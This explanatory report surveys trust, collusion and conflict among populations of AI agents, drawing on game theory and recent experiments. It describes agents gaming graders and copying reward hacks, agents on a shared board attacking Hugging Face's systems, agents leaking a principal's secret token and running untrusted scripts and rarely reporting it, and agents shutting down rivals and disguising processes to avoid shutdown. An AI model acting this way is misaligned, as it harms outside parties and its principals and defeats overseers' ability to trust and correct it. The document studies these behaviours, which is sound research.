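The account has important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attackers also ran, for most of the analysis. The model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it studied, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

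The counts of messages are more reliable than the claims about motives. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that had produced them, but didn't have time to check the analysis of the 100 agents carefully. OpenAI had also selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they can't show how many of the other agents with impossible tasks gave up.

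### A swarm that divided over cheating

Agents on OpenAI's board rarely objected to cheating, but the DeepMind agents divided over it. According to Clark, the 100 DeepMind agents, which ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried it would get no credit.

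The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automated grader, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that agents looking for good techniques in the library found the fraudulent proofs and copied the method. Clark reports how the population divided:

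| Group | Share of agents | Response to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs |

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14 and still lost. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so a single cheat could keep everyone else from claiming it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the whistleblowers couldn't remove a fraudulent proof, reopen a problem or punish another agent. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run. The Indian Express reports that DeepMind's researchers want swarms to have rules and graduated sanctions.

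In the same competition, some honest agents began to cheat after they saw problems disappear and nothing happen to the agents that took them. One concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

Opposition began with individual agents. One lost a difficult problem to a fraudulent proof, inspected the library and warned three peers privately. It also filed bug reports and stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit. The reports don't describe anyone coordinating these protests the way OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack. When the first proof of a problem wins, an agent that boycotts the competition leaves more problems for the cheats.

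The two sides also partly overlapped, since some converts reported the flaw they were using. All the agents ran the same model under the same ban on cheating, so developer or model family can't explain their split. What they had seen probably mattered, as most agents never learned of the flaw. Each agent also had its own mathematical persona, which may have affected its response.

This population clearly divided over a norm, but it may not have formed two trust clusters. To show that it did, researchers would need to know whether whistleblowers relied more freely on each other's work and whether they also rejected the cheats' honest proofs. The Next Web says that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the group sizes come from only one run.

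### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents cheat because they see others do it, which can't be determined from one swarm. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were instructed to report such a problem and not to write code that got around the test.

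Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could see each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. But some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. In a stronger test, planting an accepted cheat in the team's record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was well above 7% largely because the team was told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

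Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. This may not hold elsewhere, since in a study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round when the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends on the task.

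Agents responded more to signs that a cheat had been accepted than to a cheating teammate's recommendation of it. When a cheating teammate recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the recommendation. A warning from an honest teammate cut the number to 18. But even with the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it had no mark.

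This may explain why the DeepMind whistleblowers had so little effect, since the library had already accepted the fraudulent proofs by the time they raised the alarm. Approval doesn't fully explain the cheating, though. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still cheated, so they may have mainly needed a method that worked.

### What agents believed, and how they treated outsiders

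On OpenAI's board, agents were more willing to act on a claim once a peer had reproduced it. After one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, a second agent reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. The name on a message was weaker evidence, because anyone could post under any name. After an accidental impersonation on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

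Reproduction couldn't protect the agents from claims they had no easy way to test. One such claim, that the grader would read their records, shaped most of the board's work for days. It came from a research paper about the benchmark and was apparently false for OpenAI's version of the test. Similarly, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that, for four of the eight models tested, the populations confidently adopted false claims. The network's connectivity did not explain the outcome.

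Neither population was clearly hostile to outsiders simply for being outsiders. On OpenAI's board, agents that discovered the channel could read it, ask for help and join a project. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get information, apparently without distrusting or resenting it. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and mostly ignored them. The attack still harmed Hugging Face, so a group can collude against outsiders without being hostile to them.

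The DeepMind whistleblowers distrusted other agents with good reason, because they had seen fraudulent proofs. Their distrust was a response to conduct, so it wasn't favouritism in the strict sense.

Agents in both populations could raise objections through their channels but couldn't enforce them. The veto on emailing the dataset's owner worked because the agent had asked first and was willing to accept the answer, whereas the agents that cheated in the DeepMind population didn't ask anyone for permission.

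### How large can a group be and still agree?

Hundreds of agents on OpenAI's board ended up working on the same attack, although agreement can be harder in larger groups. De Marzo, Castellano and García studied this by showing a model its peers' opinions on a question with two possible answers. As restated in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), the probability that the model chooses the first answer is

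P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of peers who favour the first answer minus the share who favour the second, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

If every agent chooses this way, the expected lead in the next round is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). For a small lead, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. In a group split 55 to 45, for example, m is 0.1. If β is 2, the next split is about 60 to 40, and the majority keeps growing. If β is 0.5, the next split is about 52.5 to 47.5, and the group drifts towards an even division.

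For Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, β fell to 1 at a group size of about 50, so larger groups of these agents would not settle on a common answer by following the majority. For more capable models, De Marzo and colleagues could establish only that the limit on group size was at least about 1,000. Today's models are newer still, so the figure of 50 is weak evidence about their limit.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* argues that the limit comes from perception. A model reading a long list of opinions has trouble detecting a narrow majority, but recognises a 75 to 25 split at any group size. If this is right, showing agents a tally might remove the limit. The agents on OpenAI's board didn't need to read 1,200 opinions, because they could follow an assignment or build on a result that a peer had reproduced.

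Agents can also struggle to agree when they have no stake in the answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of such agents to settle on a number. Even without saboteurs, the groups did not reliably agree, and larger groups did worse. Most failures happened because the discussion stalled or ran out of time.

More communication doesn't necessarily help agents agree. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents in a network chose between red and blue. With most of the open models tested, the largest connected group of one colour was smaller when neighbours could talk. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its agents favoured red from the start, and with communication all of their largest groups were red. A population can therefore look united largely because its members began with the same preference.

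## How can a group tell members from impostors?

When members of a group help each other and refuse everyone else, an outsider gains by posing as a member. A name alone does little to prevent this. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that in six weeks, the agents on the German wiki posted under 3,700 names they had chosen themselves. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers who found the posts could see only what the agents wrote there, including the agents' claim to come from OpenAI.

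### The secret handshake and its mimics

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson showed how a signal can start cooperation in a population stuck in a bad outcome. He introduced a mutant that gives a signal, which he called a secret handshake, and looks for the same signal in others. Giving the signal doesn't lower the mutant's payoff. If its partner gives the signal too, the mutant switches to an action that is better for both, and otherwise it acts like everyone else and loses nothing.

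Suppose every agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each earns 1 per game. If 10% of agents start using a handshake to recognize each other, and cooperate only with each other, they earn 3 from a tenth of their partners and 1 from the rest. They average 1.2 while the other agents still earn 1, so the handshake spreads.

But a mimic can give the handshake and then defect. In a population of 80% honest handshakers and 20% mimics, an honest agent earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, while a mimic earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The mimics spread until every agent gives the handshake and none cooperates. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) adds that if giving the handshake slightly lowers an agent's payoff, agents that defect without giving it earn more than the mimics and replace them, which returns the population to its starting point.

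The handshake works better when a mimic has nothing to gain. If two agents would both benefit from switching to a faster data format, an agent that signals its readiness and then keeps the old format hurts itself. Robson's argument concerns games of this kind, which have several stable outcomes, some better than others. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains that the handshake can fail even in these games if the existing population already uses every available signal, or if it responds to the new signal in a way that leaves the mutants worse off.

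Dealing only with neighbours may also help. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) studies agents with eight possible strategies, including the honest handshake and the mimic's version, and reports that signalling can support cooperation on a network. A likely reason is that mimics end up surrounded by their own copies, much as selfish agents do on Hammond and Axelrod's grid.

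### What makes a signal hard to fake

A signal, such as a joining fee, separates honest members from impostors if it costs more than an impostor could gain by joining but less than membership is worth to an honest agent. Suppose agents outside the group earn 1 a round and honest members earn 3. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 2 a round is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. If the group expels an impostor after one betrayal, the impostor earns 5 once, which is 4 more than it would have earned outside. A fee between 4 and 20 therefore keeps impostors out while still making it worthwhile for honest agents to join.

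The fee works only if the group notices betrayals quickly. An impostor that goes undetected for seven rounds gains about 20.9, which is more than an honest agent gains from permanent membership. Any fee high enough to deter that impostor would also deter honest agents.

The ideal signal is very easy for members to produce and too hard for anyone else. Digital signatures come close. An agent with a secret key can sign a message instantly, while forging the signature without the key would take an impossible amount of computing. But anyone who copies the key can sign just as easily. A group of language-model agents also can't rely on its members' style or general knowledge to identify them, because any other copy of the model can reproduce both.

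### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Even if a group keeps a perfect public record of its members' conduct, an agent that can change its name freely can escape a bad history. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). The group can't tell whether a newcomer is an honest stranger or a returning cheat. If it treats newcomers as well as established members, cheats lose nothing by starting again.

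The group can solve this by making newcomers pay dues, such as a period of poor treatment by established members. With the usual payoffs, a member that cheats earns 5 instead of 3, but has to pay the dues, F, under a new name in the next round. Cheating doesn't pay if δF is at least 2, and so if

F ≥ 2 / δ.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the dues must be at least 2.22 to deter an agent that would rather be honest than pay repeatedly. Dues of 2.22 won't stop an agent that defects whatever happens, so the fee for keeping out such impostors was 4.

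Agents that start small must do so again with each new partner, whereas an agent with a public record owes dues only once per name. An honest newcomer still owes as much as a returning cheat. Suppose the discount factor of 0.9 is the chance that an agent will still be active in the next round, and new agents replace those that leave. A tenth of the population then owes dues in any round, and the average loss per agent is 0.22 points, or 11% of the 2 points a round that agents gain by cooperating. If half the agents leave every round, the dues rise to 4 points and the average loss rises to 2, which cancels the whole gain.

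Dues therefore work poorly for agents that exist for only a few minutes, such as the helpers a coding agent starts for one job. These agents would do better to inherit their principal's standing.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than dues do. Entry fees allow the group to trust newcomers at once, but exclude honest agents that have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick instead propose giving each participant a single name that it can't replace. An authority would issue these names, using encryption so that even it couldn't tell who held which. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the principal, because a principal can always start another agent.

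The low trust that most of Chen's models placed in newcomers may therefore be reasonable when agents can easily take new names, but the same caution only keeps honest agents out if names can't be changed.

### One principal with many agents

A cheat can also pose as many separate agents at once, which is called a Sybil attack. The fake agents can praise each other, outvote honest members or make a false claim look independently confirmed. Douceur named the attack in 2002, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

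Douceur considered whether a group could detect such an attack without a central authority. The group could, for example, give each agent a puzzle that takes one computer an hour and require all the answers at the same time. An attacker with one computer could then pass the test under only one name. But an attacker with 1,000 computers could pass under 1,000 names, and the group can't make the puzzle harder without excluding honest agents that have only one computer. If the tests don't happen at the same time, the attacker needs fewer computers because it can reuse them.

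The group also can't safely rely on members to vouch for each other. If three members have to support each newcomer, an attacker that gets three false agents accepted can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

How many false agents are needed to capture a group depends on how the group makes decisions. In a simple vote, 51 false agents can defeat 50 honest ones. Fewer may be enough when agents imitate each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that a committed minority of language-model agents could overturn a naming convention the rest had adopted, and that the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models. In Vaid's networks, a single planted cheat was enough to spread cheating on one problem but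 not on another. These thresholds are all numbers of agents, so they offer little assurance of safety if one principal can supply as many agents as it needs.

### How EigenTrust spreads trust

A group can limit this damage by giving more weight to ratings from agents it already trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed EigenTrust to do this in file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake files. Each agent scores every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, and counts negative scores as zero. It then divides each score by the total of its scores, so its ratings add up to 1 and it can't gain influence by praising everyone.

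The algorithm repeatedly updates every agent's score. Write t for the scores, c with subscripts i and j for the share of agent i's rating that goes to agent j, and p for the trust that each agent is given at the start. The new score of agent j is

(1 − a) × (the sum, over every agent i, of c_ij × t_i) + a × p_j.

The number a sets the weight given to starting trust. Ratings from high-scoring agents count for more, and the agents that the group trusted at the start always receive some trust.

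Suppose A and B are the starting agents, with 0.5 each, and a is 0.2. A and B each give 0.8 of their rating to the other and 0.2 to C, whose work is mediocre. At first, C splits its rating evenly between A and B. It then creates a fake fourth agent, D, gives D its whole rating, and has D give its whole rating to C.

In the first update, C's score becomes 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.16, and D's score is still 0. In the second update, D receives 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 from C. The table shows where the scores settle and how they change if the group starts by trusting other agents.

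| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No D, start from A and B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – |
| D added, start from A and B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D added, start from all four | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| D added, start from C and D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C raises its own score from 0.14 to 0.25 by inventing D, and C and D together score 0.44. More false agents wouldn't raise that total, because C and D already pass all their trust to each other. The attack depends on the small amount of trust that A and B give C. Without it, C and D would have scored zero, however many false agents C created.

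The last three rows use the same ratings and differ only in the choice of starting agents, which determines whether A and B hold more than half of the trust or none. The ratings could look the same if C and D were honest and A and B were the impostors. The algorithm therefore can't determine which pair belongs in the group, so somebody has to decide that before running it.

An agent that no trusted agent has rated scores zero, so honest strangers face the same obstacle as impostors. EigenTrust sends 10% of requests to agents with a score of zero so that newcomers can earn a rating, but this also means impostors can receive requests and do harm.

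### What no reputation system can do

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that any reputation system that calculates scores only from the pattern of ratings must treat some names differently from others, as EigenTrust does with its starting agents. Otherwise, an attacker can defeat the system by creating a false copy of the entire network, with a false agent for every real one and the same ratings between them. The false copy of the most trusted agent is then in exactly the same position as the original, so the system has to give it the same score.

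A system that calculates trust from one agent's point of view can better resist false agents. Suppose A scores each agent by the strongest chain of ratings leading to it, multiplying the ratings along the chain. A rates C directly at 0.2, and the chain through B gives only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so C scores 0.2. Every chain from A to D passes through C, so neither D nor any number of false agents like it can raise C's score.

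However, D also gets a score of 0.2, so C can still seek work under two names. An agent that starts from someone other than A may also reach different conclusions. Two groups with no chain of ratings between them will give each other a score of zero, even if every agent in both is honest.

### Credentials, attestation and registries

A group can ask agents to prove their identity instead of inferring it from ratings. Each of the three available methods proves something specific about an agent, but not that the agent is trustworthy.

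| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | The sender has a key that an issuer has linked to a name | Who else has the key, and how the agent will behave |
| Attestation | A secure chip recorded which software a computer loaded | What instructions the agent received later, and what the model will do with them |
| Registry | A name has an entry, often with an owner and an address | Whether the owner is honest or has a hundred other entries |

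Signed credentials are the most widely used way to tell members from impostors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has signed its requests to websites since 2025, so a site can check where they come from. Cloud services also use attestation, which lets one computer check what software another is running. Since 2024, Apple's devices have used it to check the company's AI servers before sending them personal data. Protecting customers from a server's operator in this way is easier than having two rival agents check each other. If an agent's model runs on someone else's computer, attesting the small program that calls the model proves little. Agents also have registries, such as the one in the ERC-8004 blockchain protocol, but no common system. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend.

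Many agents have no identity of their own. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that was helping an engineer with design work and needed details of the company's cloud systems. The engineer was already logged in, so the agent used the engineer's credentials, which were genuine but identified the engineer rather than the agent. The article promotes a product that addresses this problem, but the case doesn't depend on the product.

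Access tokens are weaker than signatures because the agent has to send the secret itself, and anyone who obtains a token can use it. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, briefly left its tokens unsecured. A security researcher quoted by iAfrica said anyone could take one and pretend to be another agent.

An impostor may not need to steal anything if a genuine member directs agents to a name that nobody owns, because the impostor can register it. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on researchers who scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors and other large companies for files written to guide AI agents. On 120 sites, these files directed agents to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and offered harmless packages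 that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report arrived within an hour. A credential for the company's website wouldn't have prevented this, because the file came from the company.

### A forum that asked for a secret

In November 2026, the company AE Studio published a test of what agents do when the group they want to join may not be trustworthy. Nine models, each running as a coding agent, had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that a forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but demanded the token and asked newcomers to run a setup script first.

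| Condition | Shared the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum of 24 agents, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |

When AE Studio told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

The forum's demands do not help it tell members from impostors. Meeting them, like paying a joining fee, would be evidence about an agent only if the agent or its principal willingly gave up something of its own. Here the agent gave away something that belonged to its principal, against explicit instructions, so a careless agent could meet the demands more easily than a careful one.

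GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 did much of the leaking. If those 50 trials were among the 181, the other models shared the token in about 21% of their trials. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds that content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

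The published figures don't show whether the crowd made the difference, because they compare an ordinary forum with the combination of 24 agents, a demand and an offer of help. A single stranger making the same offer might have been as effective. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one peer asks for a secret token, claiming to be an authorised agent that needs it for its work. The tested agents handed it over within a round or two when they had no rule against sharing it. When they had one, some kept refusing through a long series of requests, although they couldn't check the peer's authority.

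*SwarmLeak* (2026) compares one attacker with a team of four on the same budget of 200,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The teams obtained protected data in about 98% of runs against the most vulnerable model, but in none against Muse Glimmer 30B. GLM 5.2 leaked in fewer than 1% of runs, yet the closely related GLM-5.3 was among the worst in AE Studio's test. The two tests differ in many ways, so the contrast may reflect the situations more than the models. An agent that resists a direct attack might still give in when a stranger offers to help it finish its job.

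Developers train models to work as helpers for other agents, and Redwood Research suggests that one reason agents comply may be that this training teaches them to do what any peer asks, even a peer outside their team. If so, these agents never consider whether the stranger is a member. This is still a hypothesis, based partly on the reasoning of agents in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson points out that the agents on that board had probably found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to recruit.

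AE Studio's agents hadn't selected themselves in this way, at least in the main test. *AI Agents Security Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes 49 further runs in which agents could learn about the forum only from leftover notes. In these runs, 80% opened the forum and 59% signed up to join a group of strangers, but only three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

The agents seldom reported what they had done. Only 8 of the 43 that gave away the token told their users without being asked, and only 15 of 117 mentioned running the script. (These totals must include runs outside the main 181, since 15% of 181 is about 27.) When AE Studio asked directly, all 43 admitted sharing the token and 109 of the 117 admitted running the script. A principal may learn much more by asking its agents about their dealings with outsiders than by waiting for a report, but by then the secret has already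 been shared. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises companies to keep secrets where agents can't reach them, which protects the secrets even if an agent can't tell a colleague from an impostor.

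## What turns distrust between groups into conflict, and what ends it?

A group that can't tell members from impostors has good reason to guard against everyone outside it. Guarding can be harmless, such as checking an outsider's work. It leads to conflict when one side protects itself in a way that hurts the other, and the other does the same. Most of the theory about this comes from the study of states, which often have no higher authority to enforce agreements between them. Agents with different principals can be in the same position.

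### When both sides want peace

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side does better by defecting even when it is sure that the other will cooperate. Many conflicts aren't like that. Suppose two teams of agents share a server, and each gets the most done if neither interferes with the other. Each team could also lock the other out. The payoffs then form an assurance game:

| | Other team shows restraint | Other team locks it out |
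|---|---|---|
| Team shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Team locks the other out | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A team earns 2 by exploiting the other's restraint, 1 when both defend themselves, and 0 when it is the only one to show restraint. Write p for the chance that the other team shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3p, and a lockout is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, and so when

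p ≥ 0.5.

Here, confidence in the other side is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. At p = 0.8, restraint is worth 2.4 and a lockout 1.8. At p = 0.3, restraint is worth 0.9 and a lockout 1.3. Mutual restraint and mutual lockout are both stable, so two teams that want the same thing can end up in either, depending on what they expect of each other.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), uses this game to explain why states that all prefer peace still arm. In its version, taken from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who prefers venison may still leave because he suspects that a second hunter doesn't trust a third. The more participants there are, the more confidence each needs in the others. If there are two other teams on the server and each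 independently shows restraint with probability p, the probability that both do is p². This must be at least 0.5, so each team must be about 71% sure of each of the others.

As in the invoice case, the threshold rises with the harm a betrayal would do. If a lockout destroyed a team's work and left it with −4 instead of 0, the team would need 83% confidence to hold back. If good backups left it with 0.5, it would need only 33%. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

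### How a precaution starts a fight

One team's precautions can alarm the other. Jervis calls this problem among states the security dilemma: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe.

Suppose team A thinks there is a 70% chance that team B wants peace and will show restraint, and a 30% chance that B is an exploiter. B then restricts access to a shared folder. A believes that a peaceful team would do this 30% of the time, as a precaution, and an exploiter 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate that B is peaceful falls to

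(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47.

That is below 50%, so A restricts access to its own folders. But B was peaceful all along and began with the same 70% confidence in A. If B interprets A's response in the same way, its estimate also falls to 47%, and both teams now do better by locking each other out.

B mistakenly treated A's response as unprovoked. A peaceful team that had just lost access to a folder would be about as likely to respond this way as an exploiter, so the response should hardly change B's opinion of A. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that the new NATO treaty could worry only nations planning aggression. Someone who believes this will take any objection to the treaty as a sign of guilt.

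But understanding A's motive isn't enough to protect B. A is now guarding itself, whatever it first intended, so B also has to change A's mind. Being too understanding can be dangerous too. Jervis notes that British leaders treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when the two look different. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, whereas a navy that protects shipping can also blockade a coast. For agents, a private backup is like the bars because it threatens no one. But an agent that takes sole control of a shared server to protect its own work can also delete everyone else's.

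Agents have fought over shared resources even when nobody gave them opposing goals. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 describes one accidental case. Agents assigned to solve maths problems sometimes started in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared limit on how often they could call outside services. Many shut down the other agents and disguised their own processes to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of particular words. These agents didn't know they had rivals, so they couldn't have reassured them.

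Agents can also harm each other without misreading anything. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Concessions that an exploiter wouldn't make

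A side can't earn trust just by saying it wants peace, because an exploiter would say the same. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, therefore studies costly signals. His central result is that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession then reassures the other side because only a trustworthy side would make it.

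Finding a concession of the right size is difficult. Suppose the two teams share ten equally valuable databases, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy team has the payoffs in the table above. An exploiter has the same payoffs, except that it earns 4 instead of 2 when it locks out a team that shows restraint. Given the 40% chance, a trustworthy team won't risk all ten databases at once.

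The teams can instead proceed in two steps, first leaving some of the databases open to each other and then the rest. If either team locks the other out in the first step, both defend themselves in the second. The table shows each type's average payoff, assuming the other team shows restraint in the first step if it is trustworthy and locks its partner out if it is an exploiter.

| Databases in first step | Trustworthy team shows restraint | Trustworthy team locks other out | Exploiter pretends, then strikes | Exploiter strikes at once |
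|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| 9 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.08 |

If the first step puts two databases at stake, an exploiter does better by pretending to be trustworthy, so restraint doesn't show which kind of team it is. With nine at stake, even a trustworthy team won't take the risk. With six, a trustworthy team shows restraint, while an exploiter takes advantage immediately because it would give up too much by waiting. Two teams that get through this step can safely open the remaining four databases.

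This qualifies the advice to start small: a partner that might be pretending has to pass up something it really wants.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about how often reassurance is possible. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. Others reply that peaceful states can always find a signal that is credible without being too risky to send. In the example, either side could be right, depending on how much the teams trust each other. A suitable first step exists if each team gives the other at least a one-in-six chance of being trustworthy. Below that, any step large enough to deter an exploiter from pretending to be trustworthy is too risky for a trustworthy team.

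### Why sides fight when a deal would be cheaper

Sides can also want different things, and then mutual reassurance doesn't settle who gets what. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) points out that fighting is still puzzling, because it harms both sides. Suppose two sides contest something worth 100, the stronger would win 80% of the time, and a fight would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the stronger side and 20 − 10 = 10 to the weaker one. Both would do better with any deal that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 than by fighting.

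Fearon's first explanation is that sides have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the stronger side privately knows that it would win 95% of the time, it expects 85 from a fight and won't accept less. If the weaker side thinks its opponent would win only 70% of the time, it expects 20 from a fight and won't let its opponent have more than 80, so no deal satisfies both. The stronger side can't solve this by announcing its strength, because it would say the same thing if it were bluffing.

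The second explanation is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the two sides agree to split the 100 into 80 and 20, and the deal requires the weaker side to give up its defences. Its opponent could then take everything. If the weaker side expects this, the deal is worth nothing to it, so it prefers a fight worth 10. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to states that compete to build very capable AI, and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

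Software agents might find both problems easier to solve than states do. They could show each other their instructions, or hand control of a contested resource to a program that neither side can change. But each side would have to verify that the instructions or the program were genuine, and an agent that controls the whole machine can undo almost any arrangement made on it.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

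Anthropic's conflicting-instructions experiment had elements of all these problems. Anthropic says that a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had instructions to translate the same Python program, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

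All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Each agent was only following its instructions, but an agent whose work is repeatedly overwritten can easily make this mistake. The agents grew more aggressive in protecting their own work and sabotaging the others', and some disguised their programs as another agent's.

One agent, running Mythos Preview, considered cutting off the others' access. It called the step "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone. Cutting off access would both protect the agent's own work and defeat the others' work.

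Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict had no resolution when the episode ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

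The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, and many were far from peaceful before that. Mythos models often locked out the other agents first, and in some episodes the winner then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. More capable agents may therefore be better at ending a conflict but also quicker to do damage at the start.

Passivity may reward the most aggressive agent. If mutual defence in the assurance game were worth −1 instead of 1, a team would always do better to show restraint. It would get 3 rather than 2 if the other team showed restraint, and 0 rather than −1 if the other team defended itself. An opponent that knew this could lock the team out without fear of retaliation. In the related game of Chicken, as Jervis describes it, each side wants to exploit the other but both fear a breakdown most, so the side that seems more willing to risk one gets its way.

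### What ended the fights

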